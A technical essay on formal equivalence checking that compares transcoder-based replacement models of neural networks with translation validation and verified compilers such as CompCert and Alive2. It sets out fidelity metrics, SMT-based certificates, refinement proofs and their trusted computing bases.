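# Formal equivalence checking for replacement models of neural networks

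## Replacement models and what it means to check them

Formal equivalence checking means proving that two programs or circuits give the same results on every input in a stated range. Compiler engineers use it to confirm that a translated program still does what the original did. Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network gets from its input to its output. The arithmetic inside a language model is very hard to follow, so they often train a second, more readable network, called a *replacement model*, to imitate parts of the first, and study that instead. What they learn applies to the original only as far as the imitation is accurate, which they currently judge mostly by average error on sample text. A proof would also cover inputs that nobody sampled. It is much less clear than it is for compilers how feasible such proofs are for these networks and what they would be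 worth.

### The residual stream, MLP layers and transcoders

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not overwrite a vector. It computes an update and adds it, and the running total at each token position is the *residual stream*. Each layer makes two updates in turn:

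r′ = r + Attention(r), then r″ = r′ + MLP(r′)

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes an *attention pattern*, a set of weights that determine how much every earlier position contributes. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Most models also divide the vector by a measure of its size before each update, a step called normalization.

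The numbers in the middle of an MLP layer are its neurons, and they are the obvious place to look for meaning. Unfortunately a single neuron often activates in many unrelated contexts. The usual remedy is to train a wider network in which only a few units, or *features*, are active at a time, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does this for a layer's activations: it takes them in and reconstructs the same activations from a small number of active features. That gives a readable account of what the layer represents, but the MLP's own computation stays as opaque as before. A *transcoder* has the same shape and a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, so it can stand in for the computation itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024),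 define it, up to notation, as

TC(x) = D · ReLU(E · x + b) + c

Here x is the MLP's input and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of the matrix E determines how strongly one feature activates, the corresponding column of D is the vector that the feature adds to the output, and b and c are constant offsets. Training minimises the squared distance between MLP(x) and TC(x) plus a penalty on total feature activation, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. The two terms conflict, so a trained transcoder is always a compromise between accuracy and readability.

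*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses a variant called the *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature takes its input at one layer but writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the reconstruction at layer 10 is a sum of contributions from features at layers 1 to 10. This shortens the explanations, because one feature can often replace the chain of near-identical features that ordinary transcoders use to pass the same signal upward. The team trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer research model (up to 10 million features) and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model (up to 30 million).

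### Building a replacement model, then patching it

To build a replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues substitute the transcoder's reconstruction for every MLP output. Attention runs as usual. The transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model its inputs contain the errors of the layers below, so errors can compound. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts.

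That is a wide gap for anyone who wants to explain the original, so they build a *local replacement model* for each prompt they study. They run the original on the prompt and record its internal values. At every MLP layer, they compute the error term, e = MLP(x₀) − TC(x₀), where x₀ is the recorded input, and add e to the transcoder's output as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at their recorded values. Freezing them makes the influence of one feature on the next linear, so they can draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.

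The local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model on the prompt it was built for. The first layer's input is x₀, so its patched output is TC(x₀) + MLP(x₀) − TC(x₀), which equals MLP(x₀). The second layer therefore also receives its recorded input, and the same cancellation happens there and in each later layer. A transcoder with random weights would also produce an exact match, with larger error terms. The match therefore doesn't show how the replacement model behaves on any other input.

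What happens elsewhere depends on a different quantity. Feed the patched layer a new input x, and its deviation from the original is

[TC(x) − TC(x₀)] − [MLP(x) − MLP(x₀)]

so the patch helps only if the transcoder's output *changes* in the way the MLP's output changes. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which is exact at one point and drifts away from it. They also measured the drift, by nudging the activations of both models and comparing the effects. One layer later the effects were reasonably similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Later users of the method attach the same restriction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the local model as identical to the original only on the given input,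 and in *DifFRACT* (2026), which carries the construction over to an image generator, the match holds for one prompt and one step of the generation process, up to floating-point error.

### How researchers score the imitation

Without the patches, the score depends on how well the transcoders imitate the MLPs. The most direct measure of this is *reconstruction error*, the distance between the transcoder's output and the MLP's output, divided by the size of the MLP's output. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model, with 88 features active per token on average, and 21.7% for Haiku, with 235. For a chess-playing transformer, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) gives error ratios below 0.3 and explained variance above 0.6 for every replaced layer, including attention layers. The definitions differ somewhat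 between papers, so it is risky to rank these numbers against each other.

Reconstruction error concerns single layers, so to test a whole replacement model, researchers compare its predictions with the original's. They either count how often the top token agrees or compute the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another (zero if they are identical). The results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. The 50% figure comes from a deliberately hard set, which excludes trivial cases by keeping only tokens that the original predicts correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on sets of 50 prompts from the task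 under study. The models, transcoders and prompts all differ, so these three figures should not be read as a record of progress.

A third kind of score comes from the attribution graph, in which the error terms appear as nodes with no inputs. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a replication effort across five organisations, compute it by adding up the influence along all paths through the graph. The *completeness score* is more lenient. It gives partial credit by measuring the share of the inputs to each important node that comes from something other than an error node. For a single example graph, from the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61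 and a completeness score of 0.80 with the cross-layer transcoder. Ordinary transcoders of the same total size reach 0.37 and 0.78. Since the local replacement model matches exactly whatever the transcoder's quality, both scores are best understood as measuring how much of that match is due to the patches.

The measures often move together, but there are exceptions. When Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders to match the original's predictions, the KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, from 0.723 to 0.705, and the reconstruction error hardly changed. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a clearer disagreement between measures. Instead of using a transcoder, they kept only the most active of the MLP's own neurons and trained a linear correction on the result. This crude replacement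 had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but a substantially higher reconstruction error. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. For an equivalence check, this means that a tight bound on a layer's output does not guarantee a tight bound on the final prediction, or the reverse.

Even perfect scores would not show that a replacement model works the same way as the original, since two networks can produce the same outputs through different internal steps. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) treats good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the mechanism.

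### An average over samples, or a statement about every input

All the scores above are averages or counts over a sample, so they can be excellent even when the two networks disagree badly on inputs outside it. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) object that researchers usually test faithfulness only on clean data, although it has been known for a decade that small, well-chosen changes to an input can disrupt a neural network's output.

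Bushnaq and colleagues show how far worst-case error can exceed average error. Their method, which does not use transcoders, splits a small language model's weights into thousands of simple pieces. Only a few pieces should matter on any given token, and the rest should be removable in any combination. Random removals raised the model's average prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. When an optimiser searched for the most damaging removals, the KL divergence from the original model reached 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. (They doubt that complete robustness to such a search would even be desirable.) The search ran over removals and not over texts, so the numbers do not transfer directly to replacement models, but a replacement model's worst-case error could likewise be far above its average. Even 320 steps do not establish a maximum, because a longer search might find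 something worse. An upper bound on the worst-case error requires a proof, since a search can only give a lower bound.

As a toy example, suppose the original is a single ReLU unit, f(x) = max(0, x), and the replacement is a JumpReLU unit, the kind used in Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders, which outputs x if x is above a threshold and zero otherwise. If the threshold is 0.5 and x ranges from −10 to 10, the two units differ only between 0 and 0.5, and their difference averaged evenly over the range is about 0.006. But the claim that they never differ by more than 0.1 is false for every x above 0.1 and up to 0.5. This interval is 2% of the range, so a test on 50 random points would miss it about 36% of the time.

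An *SMT solver* (for satisfiability modulo theories) can check without sampling whether a replacement g stays close to the original unit f across a whole range of inputs. It determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula over numbers, bit strings or arrays. Here, the user asks whether there is an x with −10 ≤ x ≤ 10 and |f(x) − g(x)| > 0.1. The solver might return x = 0.3. An input like this, on which the claimed property fails, is a *counterexample*, and anyone can confirm it by running both units on it. If the user raises the tolerance to 0.5, the formula has no solution, which proves that the bound holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

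A *sound* verifier never declares a false property proved. A *complete* verifier, given enough time, always returns either a proof or a counterexample. (This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness score of an attribution graph.) The solver in the toy case is both sound and complete. A very fast alternative is to bound each unit separately: f and g each lie between 0 and 10, so they differ by at most 10. This method is sound, but it cannot confirm the true bound of 0.5 and has to return "unknown". Testing on samples can find counterexamples, but treating a failure to find any as a proof would be unsound.

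A successful check produces a *certificate*, which records the exact statement established, with its range of inputs, tolerance, assumptions and supporting evidence. The assumptions matter as much as the numerical bound. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives an example from outside language modelling. It uses a mathematical model of a radio channel to bound the error with which a neural network reconstructs images sent by radio, then tests the system on real hardware. Across ten classes of image, the largest observed error was between 38% and 65% of the certified bound. The bound therefore held, but it applies only while the noise and phase of the real link stay within the measured limits.

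### The five parts of an equivalence claim

A claim that a replacement model is equivalent to its network must specify five things: the two objects compared, the input region where the claim holds, the distance between their results, the tolerance, and the method that supports the claim. Ladner and Althoff's definition does this for a single layer. A transcoder is *δ-equivalent* to its MLP layer on a region if their outputs differ by at most δ in every coordinate, for every activation vector in that region. The region might be every vector within a radius ε of a recorded activation. (Many papers instead use ε for the tolerance and the term ε-equivalence.) Ladner and Althoff have certified such bounds for layers of real language models. *Top-1 equivalence* uses a different distance and requires only that two networks give the same highest-scoring output everywhere in the region.

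The familiar fidelity measures fit the same scheme, and setting them side by side shows where each falls short of a guarantee.

| Claim | Two objects | Inputs covered | Distance | Tolerance or result | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Transcoder and MLP layers | Sampled text | Normalized squared error | 11.5% on average (18-layer model) | Averaging |
| Top-token agreement | Replacement model and original | Sampled prompts | Same top token or not | 50% agree (18-layer model) | Counting |
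| Local match | Local replacement model and original | One prompt | Any difference in activations or outputs | Zero, up to rounding | Construction |
| δ-equivalence | Transcoder and MLP layer | Every vector in a region | Largest coordinate difference | At most δ | Sound verifier |

The region is probably the hardest of the five to choose well. In the toy case, the two units are exactly equal if x runs from 1 to 10, but differ by up to 0.5 if it runs from −10 to 10, so a narrow enough region makes almost any replacement look perfect. Language adds a complication, because text consists of discrete tokens, while the verifiers Ladner and Althoff adapt work on continuous sets of vectors. For each token, they use the smallest convex set that contains the vectors of its synonyms. This set also contains vectors that belong to no token, so a proof over it covers more than the intended paraphrases,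 and a proof may fail because of a point that no text could produce.

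## How verified compilers guarantee that translation preserves meaning

A compiler translates a human-readable program into instructions a processor can run. A proof that this translation is correct usually covers every input the program could receive, so researchers don't have to choose an input region. Such a proof is possible because a programming language can have a *formal semantics*, a mathematical definition of what each program in the language does.

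*Compiler verification* proves once that a compiler preserves the meaning of every program it accepts. *Translation validation* checks after each run that the output preserves the meaning of the input, without verifying the compiler itself. CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, uses both.

### Checking one translation at a time

Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced translation validation in their 1998 paper of that name. They objected that verifying a compiler discourages improvements to it, because even a minor change requires redoing the proof. Their validator takes the source program and the generated code and returns either a counterexample or a proof script, which a second, much simpler program checks.

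They tested it on SIGNAL, a language for control systems. In SIGNAL, all statements take effect together at each step, and a variable may have no value at a given step. Their example program reads a number, outputs it, and counts down to 1 before reading the next, so a run might output 3, 2, 1, 5, 4. The compiler turns this into a C loop that executes one statement at a time. Partway through an iteration, the C variables hold a mixture of old and new values that matches no state of the SIGNAL program. The C variables all agree with their SIGNAL counterparts at one place near the end of the loop, called the *observation point*.

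The validator therefore uses a *refinement mapping*, a function f from C states to SIGNAL states. At the observation point, f gives each SIGNAL variable the value of its C counterpart, provided that the current iteration has produced a new one. Everywhere else it marks the variable as absent. The validator then has to prove two things:

- Every initial state of the C program maps to an initial state of the SIGNAL program.
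- Whenever the C program can step from s to s′, the SIGNAL program can step from f(s) to f(s′). A step in which nothing happens also counts.

By induction, every run of the C program then corresponds to a run that the source program allows. This property is called *refinement*, and it does not require the translated program to have every behaviour that the source allows.

The second condition has to hold only for states that the C program can reach, but those states are very hard to identify. Pnueli and colleagues instead use an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that every step preserves. They see no hope of an algorithm that finds a suitable invariant and mapping for arbitrary pairs of programs. Their tool can find both because their compiler always generates a loop of the same shape.

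Validators of this kind are still used where generated code has a fixed structure. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes one for reactor protection systems. Engineers draw a diagram of connected function blocks, and a generator turns it into C. An independent verifier then confirms that the diagram and the code contain the same blocks and connections, and that the code calls each block after the blocks that supply its inputs. The verifier shares no source code with the generator, so a single hidden fault cannot affect both.

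An optimising compiler rearranges programs much more freely. *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) describes a validator for the GNU C compiler (gcc) that compares the program before each compiler pass (the source) with the program after it (the target), without help from the compiler. The validator works out a *simulation relation*, a list of entries that each pair a point in the source with a point in the target and state some equalities between their variables. An entry is correct if the two programs, started at those points with those equalities true, make the same function calls and return the same results, with memory in the same state at each call and return.

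In Necula's main example, a loop computes g·i + 3 for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The optimiser gets rid of the multiplication by keeping a running total r and adding g to it in each round. The entry for the loop contains the equality r = g·i + 3. To check it, the validator assumes the equality and goes through one round of both loops by *symbolic execution*, which means running the code on unknowns instead of concrete values, so that the result is a formula. In the source, i becomes i + 1. In the target, r becomes r + g. The equality must still hold afterwards:

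r + g = g·(i + 1) + 3

This follows from the assumed equality by multiplying out, so a single symbolic round covers any number of iterations. (It also requires that the loop's writes to memory never overwrite g. The compiler assumes this and so does the validator, although an out-of-range array index could violate it.)

Necula ran the validator while compiling gcc itself (5,909 functions) and the Linux kernel (2,627 functions). How often it failed to prove a correct step varied widely by optimisation. For gcc, it left unproved 0.01% of the conditions that came from reordering instructions, 3.2% of those from loop optimisations and 3.5% of those from reusing earlier results. A single unproved condition raises an alarm, so some optimisations triggered false alarms in about 10% of functions. The validator also detected two known compiler bugs, one of them in a 100-line program that also set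 off three false alarms. Some incompleteness is unavoidable, since no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. A more serious problem for safety-critical work is that the validator might itself contain a bug.

### CompCert's theorem

CompCert closes that gap with proofs about the compiler's own code. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), describes how he wrote and proved most of it in Coq, a proof assistant that mechanically checks every step of a formal proof. He writes S ⇓ B for "program S runs with observable behaviour B". The obvious definition of a correct translation from S to C is that both have exactly the same behaviours:

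for all B: S ⇓ B ⇔ C ⇓ B

Leroy rejects this as too strong. The C standard leaves some choices open, such as the order in which a program evaluates parts of an expression, and the compiler has to settle on one. An optimiser may also delete a division by zero whose result nobody uses, so that the compiled program runs normally where the source would have crashed. The usable definition is refinement, restricted to programs that are *safe*, meaning that they never perform an undefined operation:

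S safe ⇒ (for all B: C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B)

For the deterministic subset of C that Leroy's compiler accepted, an equivalent statement is easier to prove. If Wrong is the set of behaviours that involve an undefined operation, the theorem is

for all S, C and all B ∉ Wrong: Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B ⇒ C ⇓ B

Under the correctness theorem, if the compiler produces code without reporting an error, and the source program runs without an undefined operation, then the compiled program has the same observable behaviour as the source program. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem. Leroy treats usefulness separately and leaves it to testing.

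The value of the theorem depends on what counts as observable behavior. According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, this includes whether the program terminates, whether it ends in an error, and every input or output operation it performs. Execution time, memory use and internal steps don't count, so the theorem is a guarantee about outputs, and the compiled program may compute them very differently.

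Properties proved of the source program therefore also hold for the machine code. If an engineer proves that the source program never sends a forbidden command, the machine code never sends one either. Interpretability researchers want their findings about a replacement model to carry over to the original in the same way.

### A simulation proof for three lines

Although the theorem is about outputs, the proof goes through the internal states of both programs and matches them step by step. Register allocation is a good pass to show this on. A source program can use any number of variables, a processor has only a few registers, and the compiler has to decide which variables can share one. Here it has put both x and y in register R:

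```
source              target
1  x = read()       1  R = read()
2  y = x + 1        2  R = R + 1
3  print(y)         3  print(R)
```

A first attempt at a relation between the two programs might be that every variable always equals its register. That fails after line 2, where x still holds the old value and R holds the new one. The failure is harmless because no later line uses x. Compiler writers call a variable *live* at a point if the program may still read its current value, and Leroy's relation requires equality only for live variables. If v is the number that the user enters, the states match as follows:

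| Point | Source | Target | Required equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before line 1 | nothing set | R arbitrary | none |
| Before line 2 | x = v | R = v | x = R |
| Before line 3 | x = v, y = v + 1 | R = v + 1 | y = R |
| After line 3 | x = v, y = v + 1 | R = v + 1 | none |

The proof goes line by line and uses only the equality from the row above. At line 1, both programs read the same v, so x = R. Line 2 sets y to x + 1 and R to R + 1. These values are equal because x = R, so now y = R. At line 3, both programs print the same number because y = R. Both programs therefore produce the same sequence of events, "read v, print v + 1", for every v.

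Written out in general, with ~ for the relation between states, each step has to satisfy this condition:

if s ~ s′ and the source steps from s to t, then the target can step from s′ to some t′ with the same events, and t ~ t′

CompCert's proof shows that translation preserves meaning for each kind of instruction, so it covers every program made of those instructions. In some passes, one source step may need several target steps. The version Leroy describes has 14 passes, and their proofs combine into one because exact preservation of meaning is transitive. The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, of which 76% are proofs and 14% are compilation algorithms.

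### An untrusted optimiser and a proved checker

In the example, we assumed that x and y can share a register. To find out which variables can share, the compiler builds a graph with a node for each variable and an edge between any two that are live at the same time. It then assigns each node a "colour", which is a register or a slot in memory, so that connected nodes have different colours. If line 3 were print(x + y), both variables would be live there, so an edge would join them and sharing R would be an error.

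Finding a good colouring is hard, and so is proving that a sophisticated colouring program always returns a valid one. Leroy leaves the colouring program unproved and uses a small checker, written and proved in Coq, to inspect each result. The checker confirms that variables joined by an edge have different locations, that no variable occupies a register reserved for something else at that point, and that integers and floating-point numbers go to locations of the right type. If any check fails, compilation stops.

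This arrangement is a *verified validator*. Its theorem is

for all S and C: Validate(S, C) = true ⇒ S ≈ C

where ≈ stands for preservation of meaning. If the checker accepts, meaning is preserved. The compiler Comp doesn't appear in the statement at all. Leroy combines the two into a new compiler that runs Comp, passes the result to Validate, and returns an error unless Validate accepts. The combination satisfies the definition of a verified compiler, however unreliable Comp is. A bad optimiser leads to more rejections, but never to wrong code.

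Jean-Baptiste Tristan and Leroy used the same method for more ambitious optimisations, including instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions so that the processor spends less time waiting, and lazy code motion, which moves computations to places where they run less often. A validator for scheduling can execute both versions of a block symbolically and compare the resulting formulas. The comparison can be slow because the validator has to traverse equal formulas to the end, and a correct optimiser normally produces equal formulas. CompCert's official releases never included the scheduler. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, report that a later variant of CompCert solved the efficiency problem by storing each distinct subformula once, so that equal formulas have the same memory address.

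An optimiser can also give the checker hints. The code for the reactor systems contains long runs of small memory copies. Berard and Kreckel wrote an untrusted program that merges neighbouring copies and attaches to each merged copy a list of the originals. The checker uses the list to confirm that the merged copy has the same effect as the originals together. A wrong list fails the check, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the list being correct.

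In *Crellvm*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2018) expanded hints into correctness proofs for LLVM, a widely used compiler framework that was not designed with proofs in mind. They modified its optimisers to output a proof with each translation, which a verified checker then examines. *Crellvm* uncovered four new miscompilation bugs in two major optimisations, two in one that moves variables from memory into registers and two in one that removes redundant computations. However, developers must extend every optimiser to produce these proofs. Alive2, a later validator for LLVM, doesn't need them but covers only a limited number of loop iterations.

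### What random testing found

A proof can be correct and still leave bugs in the finished compiler, so independent tests are valuable. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a generator of random C programs. Csmith avoids every construct whose result the C standard leaves open, so each program has only one correct output. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs, since a compiler that disagreed with the majority probably had a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in gcc and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

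CompCert also had bugs, but in different places from the other compilers. One version compiled a function that should return the value of −1 <= (1 && x) into code that returned 0. The correct value is 1, because 1 && x is always 0 or 1. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which processes the C text before the proved part begins. Two more arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor lacked a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The assembler, which turns CompCert's textual output into machine code, caught the oversized values. In about six CPU-years of testing, Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code errors in the middle of the compiler, where optimisations happen and where all the other compilers had bugs.

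This is strong evidence that the proofs worked as intended, although Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, recursion or dynamic memory allocation at the time. Regehr, one of its developers, later ran a million random programs through each of two newer CompCert versions and found no miscompilation. Leroy replied that Csmith had also helped him by finding inputs that made the compiler stop with an internal error. The theorem permits such failures, so only testing would reveal them.

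Monniaux and Boulmé later reviewed CompCert's known bugs and found none in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, where unproved code expands abstract instructions and prints them as text. For example, one variant of CompCert printed the rare instruction "nand" as "and". A more serious mistake, in the code for memory copies, produced wrong programs without warning on four processor families. Berard and Kreckel have since replaced the unproved expansion with a proved pass in their variant of CompCert.

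### What must still be trusted

Engineers call the parts whose correctness a guarantee takes for granted its *trusted computing base*. For CompCert, Monniaux and Six (2021), in *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination*, and Monniaux and Boulmé list roughly the following:

- the formal semantics of C and of the assembly language
- the unproved code at both ends of the compiler, together with the external assembler and linker
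- Coq's proof checker, the tool that converts Coq code into OCaml (an ordinary programming language), and the OCaml compiler
- the conventions by which CompCert's code exchanges data with code from other compilers, which people have compared by hand and not formally

Coq has had about one critical bug a year, but Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that anyone would accidentally prove a false theorem because of one. Leroy considers the first item the most delicate, and an episode that Monniaux and Boulmé describe supports him. In one variant of CompCert, the processor model specified that a certain type of load returns 0 when the address is invalid. But the set of invalid addresses in the proofs differs from the set on the hardware, so the real processor could return something else. All the proofs still succeeded because they were correct for the modeled processor, which didn't match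 the real one.

The program that is checked may also differ from the one that runs. CopilotVerifier, the subject of *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), checks generated C code after the ordinary compiler Clang has converted it to a lower-level form. If the user then builds the program with different settings or a different compiler, the proof may not apply to the result. The same problem arises for neural networks when a proof treats their weights and activations as exact real numbers, because the hardware rounds them.

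### From optimisers to trained networks

A trained transcoder is in much the same position as the graph-colouring program. Nobody can prove that training will produce a faithful transcoder. A verified validator would make that proof unnecessary, because the theorem holds regardless of how the candidate was produced. Training could also supply hints to the checker, as Berard and Kreckel's optimiser does.

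The original model and its replacement both still need a formal semantics. Defining one is probably easier for networks than for C, since an MLP layer and its transcoder are both explicit formulas with no undefined operations. But the semantics would cover only the numbers they compute, not the descriptions that researchers attach to features.

The requirement for an exact relation is harder to meet. A transcoder's features have no direct counterparts among the MLP's neurons, so layer outputs are the natural observation points. But all the proofs above depend on equalities such as x = R or r = g·i + 3, which survive any number of steps because the same operations on equal inputs give equal results. A trained transcoder only approximates its layer's outputs, so a checker like CompCert's would rightly reject it. A checker that required outputs to be "within δ" instead of "equal" could accept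 the transcoder, but the induction would no longer work as it stands, because the next layer can turn a difference of δ into a larger one.

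## Bounded translation validation in Alive2 and in compilers for neural networks

LLVM has about 2.6 million lines of C++ and hundreds of contributors, so nobody expects to prove it correct the way Leroy proved CompCert correct. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) instead describe Alive2, a validator that checks individual LLVM optimisations. It is fully automatic, requires no changes to the compiler, and is designed to avoid false alarms. As a trade-off, it examines only part of each program's behaviour.

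### From two functions to one query

LLVM translates C, Rust or Swift code into an intermediate language, LLVM IR, and its optimisers then rewrite one IR function into another. Alive2 takes the function before an optimisation (the source) and the function after it (the target), and proceeds as follows:

1. It replaces every loop with a fixed number of copies of the loop's body.
2. It executes both functions symbolically. Integers become strings of unknown bits and memory becomes arrays. Where two branches meet, Alive2 merges their results into one if-then-else formula. Each function ends up with formulas for its return value, its final memory, and whether it performed an undefined operation.
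3. It asks the SMT solver Z3 whether there is an input on which the target does something that the source does not allow.
4. If no such input exists, Alive2 accepts the pair as correct. If Z3 finds one, Alive2 reports it as a counterexample. If Z3 runs out of time or memory, there is no verdict.

In practice, Alive2 breaks the question in step 3 into several smaller ones, such as whether the target can perform an undefined operation when the source does not. The smaller questions are easier for the solver and lead to clearer error messages.

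### Undefined behaviour

Step 3 checks refinement rather than equality because LLVM IR deliberately leaves some results undefined, in three ways. *Immediate undefined behaviour*, such as a division by zero, allows the compiled program to do anything. *Poison* is the result of an operation that has no agreed answer, such as shifting a 32-bit number by 40 places, which ARM and x86 processors handle differently. Arithmetic on poison gives more poison, and branching on it is immediate undefined behaviour. An *undef* value, which a program gets by reading uninitialised memory, may be any value of its type and may differ each time the program uses it.

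Poison exists so that optimisers can make changes such as moving a calculation out of a loop that might never run. If an oversized shift immediately caused undefined behaviour, moving it out of the loop could break a working program. A poison value is harmless as long as nothing important depends on it, so the compiler can move the shift safely.

An optimiser may make a result more defined but never less. Write s ⊒ t if t is the same as s or more defined. Poison ⊒ t holds for every t, whereas an ordinary number is refined only by itself. The target refines the source if

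for every input x and every result t the target can give on x, the source can give some result s on x with s ⊒ t

If the source performs an immediately undefined operation on x, the target may do anything on x. If neither function has undefined or arbitrary results, the condition requires their results to be equal.

### One valid optimisation and one invalid one

A simple valid optimisation replaces x + x with x shifted left by one bit:

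```
source            target
r = add x, x      r = shl x, 1
```

If x is an ordinary number, both versions return 2x (and both drop any bit that overflows). If x is poison, both return poison. If x is undef, the source uses it twice and might read 3 and then 4, so it can return any number. The target uses x once and can return only even numbers. The source could also return any of these, so the solver finds no counterexample.

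The reverse replacement, from the shift to x + x, is wrong. Lopes and Regehr point out in *Alive2 Part 2* that x + x can be odd when x is undef, even though the shift always gives an even number. An equality check would reject both replacements, including the one compilers can safely make.

The next example fails on a poison value. The instruction "select x, y, false" returns y if x is true, and false otherwise. For ordinary truth values this is the same as "x and y", and LLVM used to replace one with the other:

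| x | y | Source: select x, y, false | Target: x and y | Repaired target: x and freeze(y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true or false | y | y | y |
| false | true or false | false | false | false |
| true | poison | poison | poison | true or false |
| false | poison | false | **poison** | false |

The last row is the counterexample because "select" ignores the option it doesn't choose, while "and" uses both inputs and so returns poison. The repair uses LLVM's "freeze" instruction, which turns poison into an arbitrary but fixed ordinary value. This also changes the third row from poison to true or false, which is allowed because anything refines poison.

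When Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on five real applications, most of the violations it found came from replacing "select" with "and" or "or".

### What an accepted pair leaves unproved

The most important bound is on loops. If Alive2 unrolls a loop k times, it excludes every execution that needs more iterations, so an accepted pair may still differ on those. In an example from *Exploring Locally Bounded Translation Validation* (Jelvani, Martin and Nagarakatte, 2026), a loop adds b[i]·c[i] to a[i] for each i from 0 upwards, and a faulty edit restricts the addition to i < 2. The two versions agree for two iterations, so Alive2 accepts the edit unless it unrolls the loop at least three times. Some optimisations need a far higher bound. Vectorisation may combine 32 iterations into one, so covering even two iterations of the optimised loop means unrolling the original 64 times.

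Alive2 also treats each function argument as either entirely undef or not undef at all, although LLVM allows some bits of a value to be undef while others are fixed. Allowing every combination of undef and fixed bits would make the number of cases doubly exponential in the number of bits. Alive2 assumes that a called function never changes the caller's local variables, even if it has received their address. It checks functions one at a time, so it doesn't cover optimisations that work across several functions.

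The limits on time and memory are different because exceeding them produces no verdict, never a wrong acceptance. Unsupported instructions can also prevent a verdict without causing a wrong acceptance. Alive2 assumes that an unsupported instruction could do almost anything, and if a counterexample depends on that assumption, it lists the instruction instead of reporting a bug.

Alive2 is not a sound verifier of refinement in general because it leaves out some executions. When it accepts a pair, this means roughly that the target refines the source on every execution within the unrolling bound, provided that no argument is partly undef, no call modifies an exposed local variable, and both Z3 and Alive2's model of LLVM IR are correct. Z3's correctness can't be taken for granted, since the team came across six bugs in it that could make it give wrong answers.

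To see how much these gaps matter, Lopes and colleagues picked 36 publicly reported LLVM bugs at random. Alive2 caught 29 and missed seven, five of them because of the assumption about local variables. Of the other two, one involved an infinite loop and one involved a loop that runs about 65,000 times before it exits.

### Results on LLVM

About 36,000 functions in LLVM's test suite test optimisations of IR. These tests rarely fail, because each one only compares the optimised code with the text a developer expected. Alive2 found 121 apparent violations of refinement in them. Of these, 43 were optimisations that go wrong when a value is undef, 18 introduced a branch on undef or poison, and 17 involved memory. Another 15 were either bugs in Alive2 or tests that fail whenever an external tool runs. The team reported 47 bugs, leaving out some that were already known, and developers had fixed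 28 of them by publication. The work also led to eight patches to the LLVM Language Reference, which defines what IR means.

Coverage was much lower on the five applications, which included the compression tool gzip and the database SQLite. The optimisers changed about 24,400 functions (counting each function once per change). The results add up as follows:

| Result | Function pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
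| Proved correct within the bounds | 5,364 | 22% |
| Violation found | 84 | 0.3% |
| Out of time (one minute per query) | 5,472 | 22% |
| Out of memory (1 GB) | 462 | 2% |
| Contains an unsupported feature | 12,840 | 53% |

Raising the time limit from one minute to five increased the number of pairs proved correct by less than 5%. Raising the unrolling bound extends each proof to more loop iterations but also causes more timeouts, so fewer pairs are proved at all.

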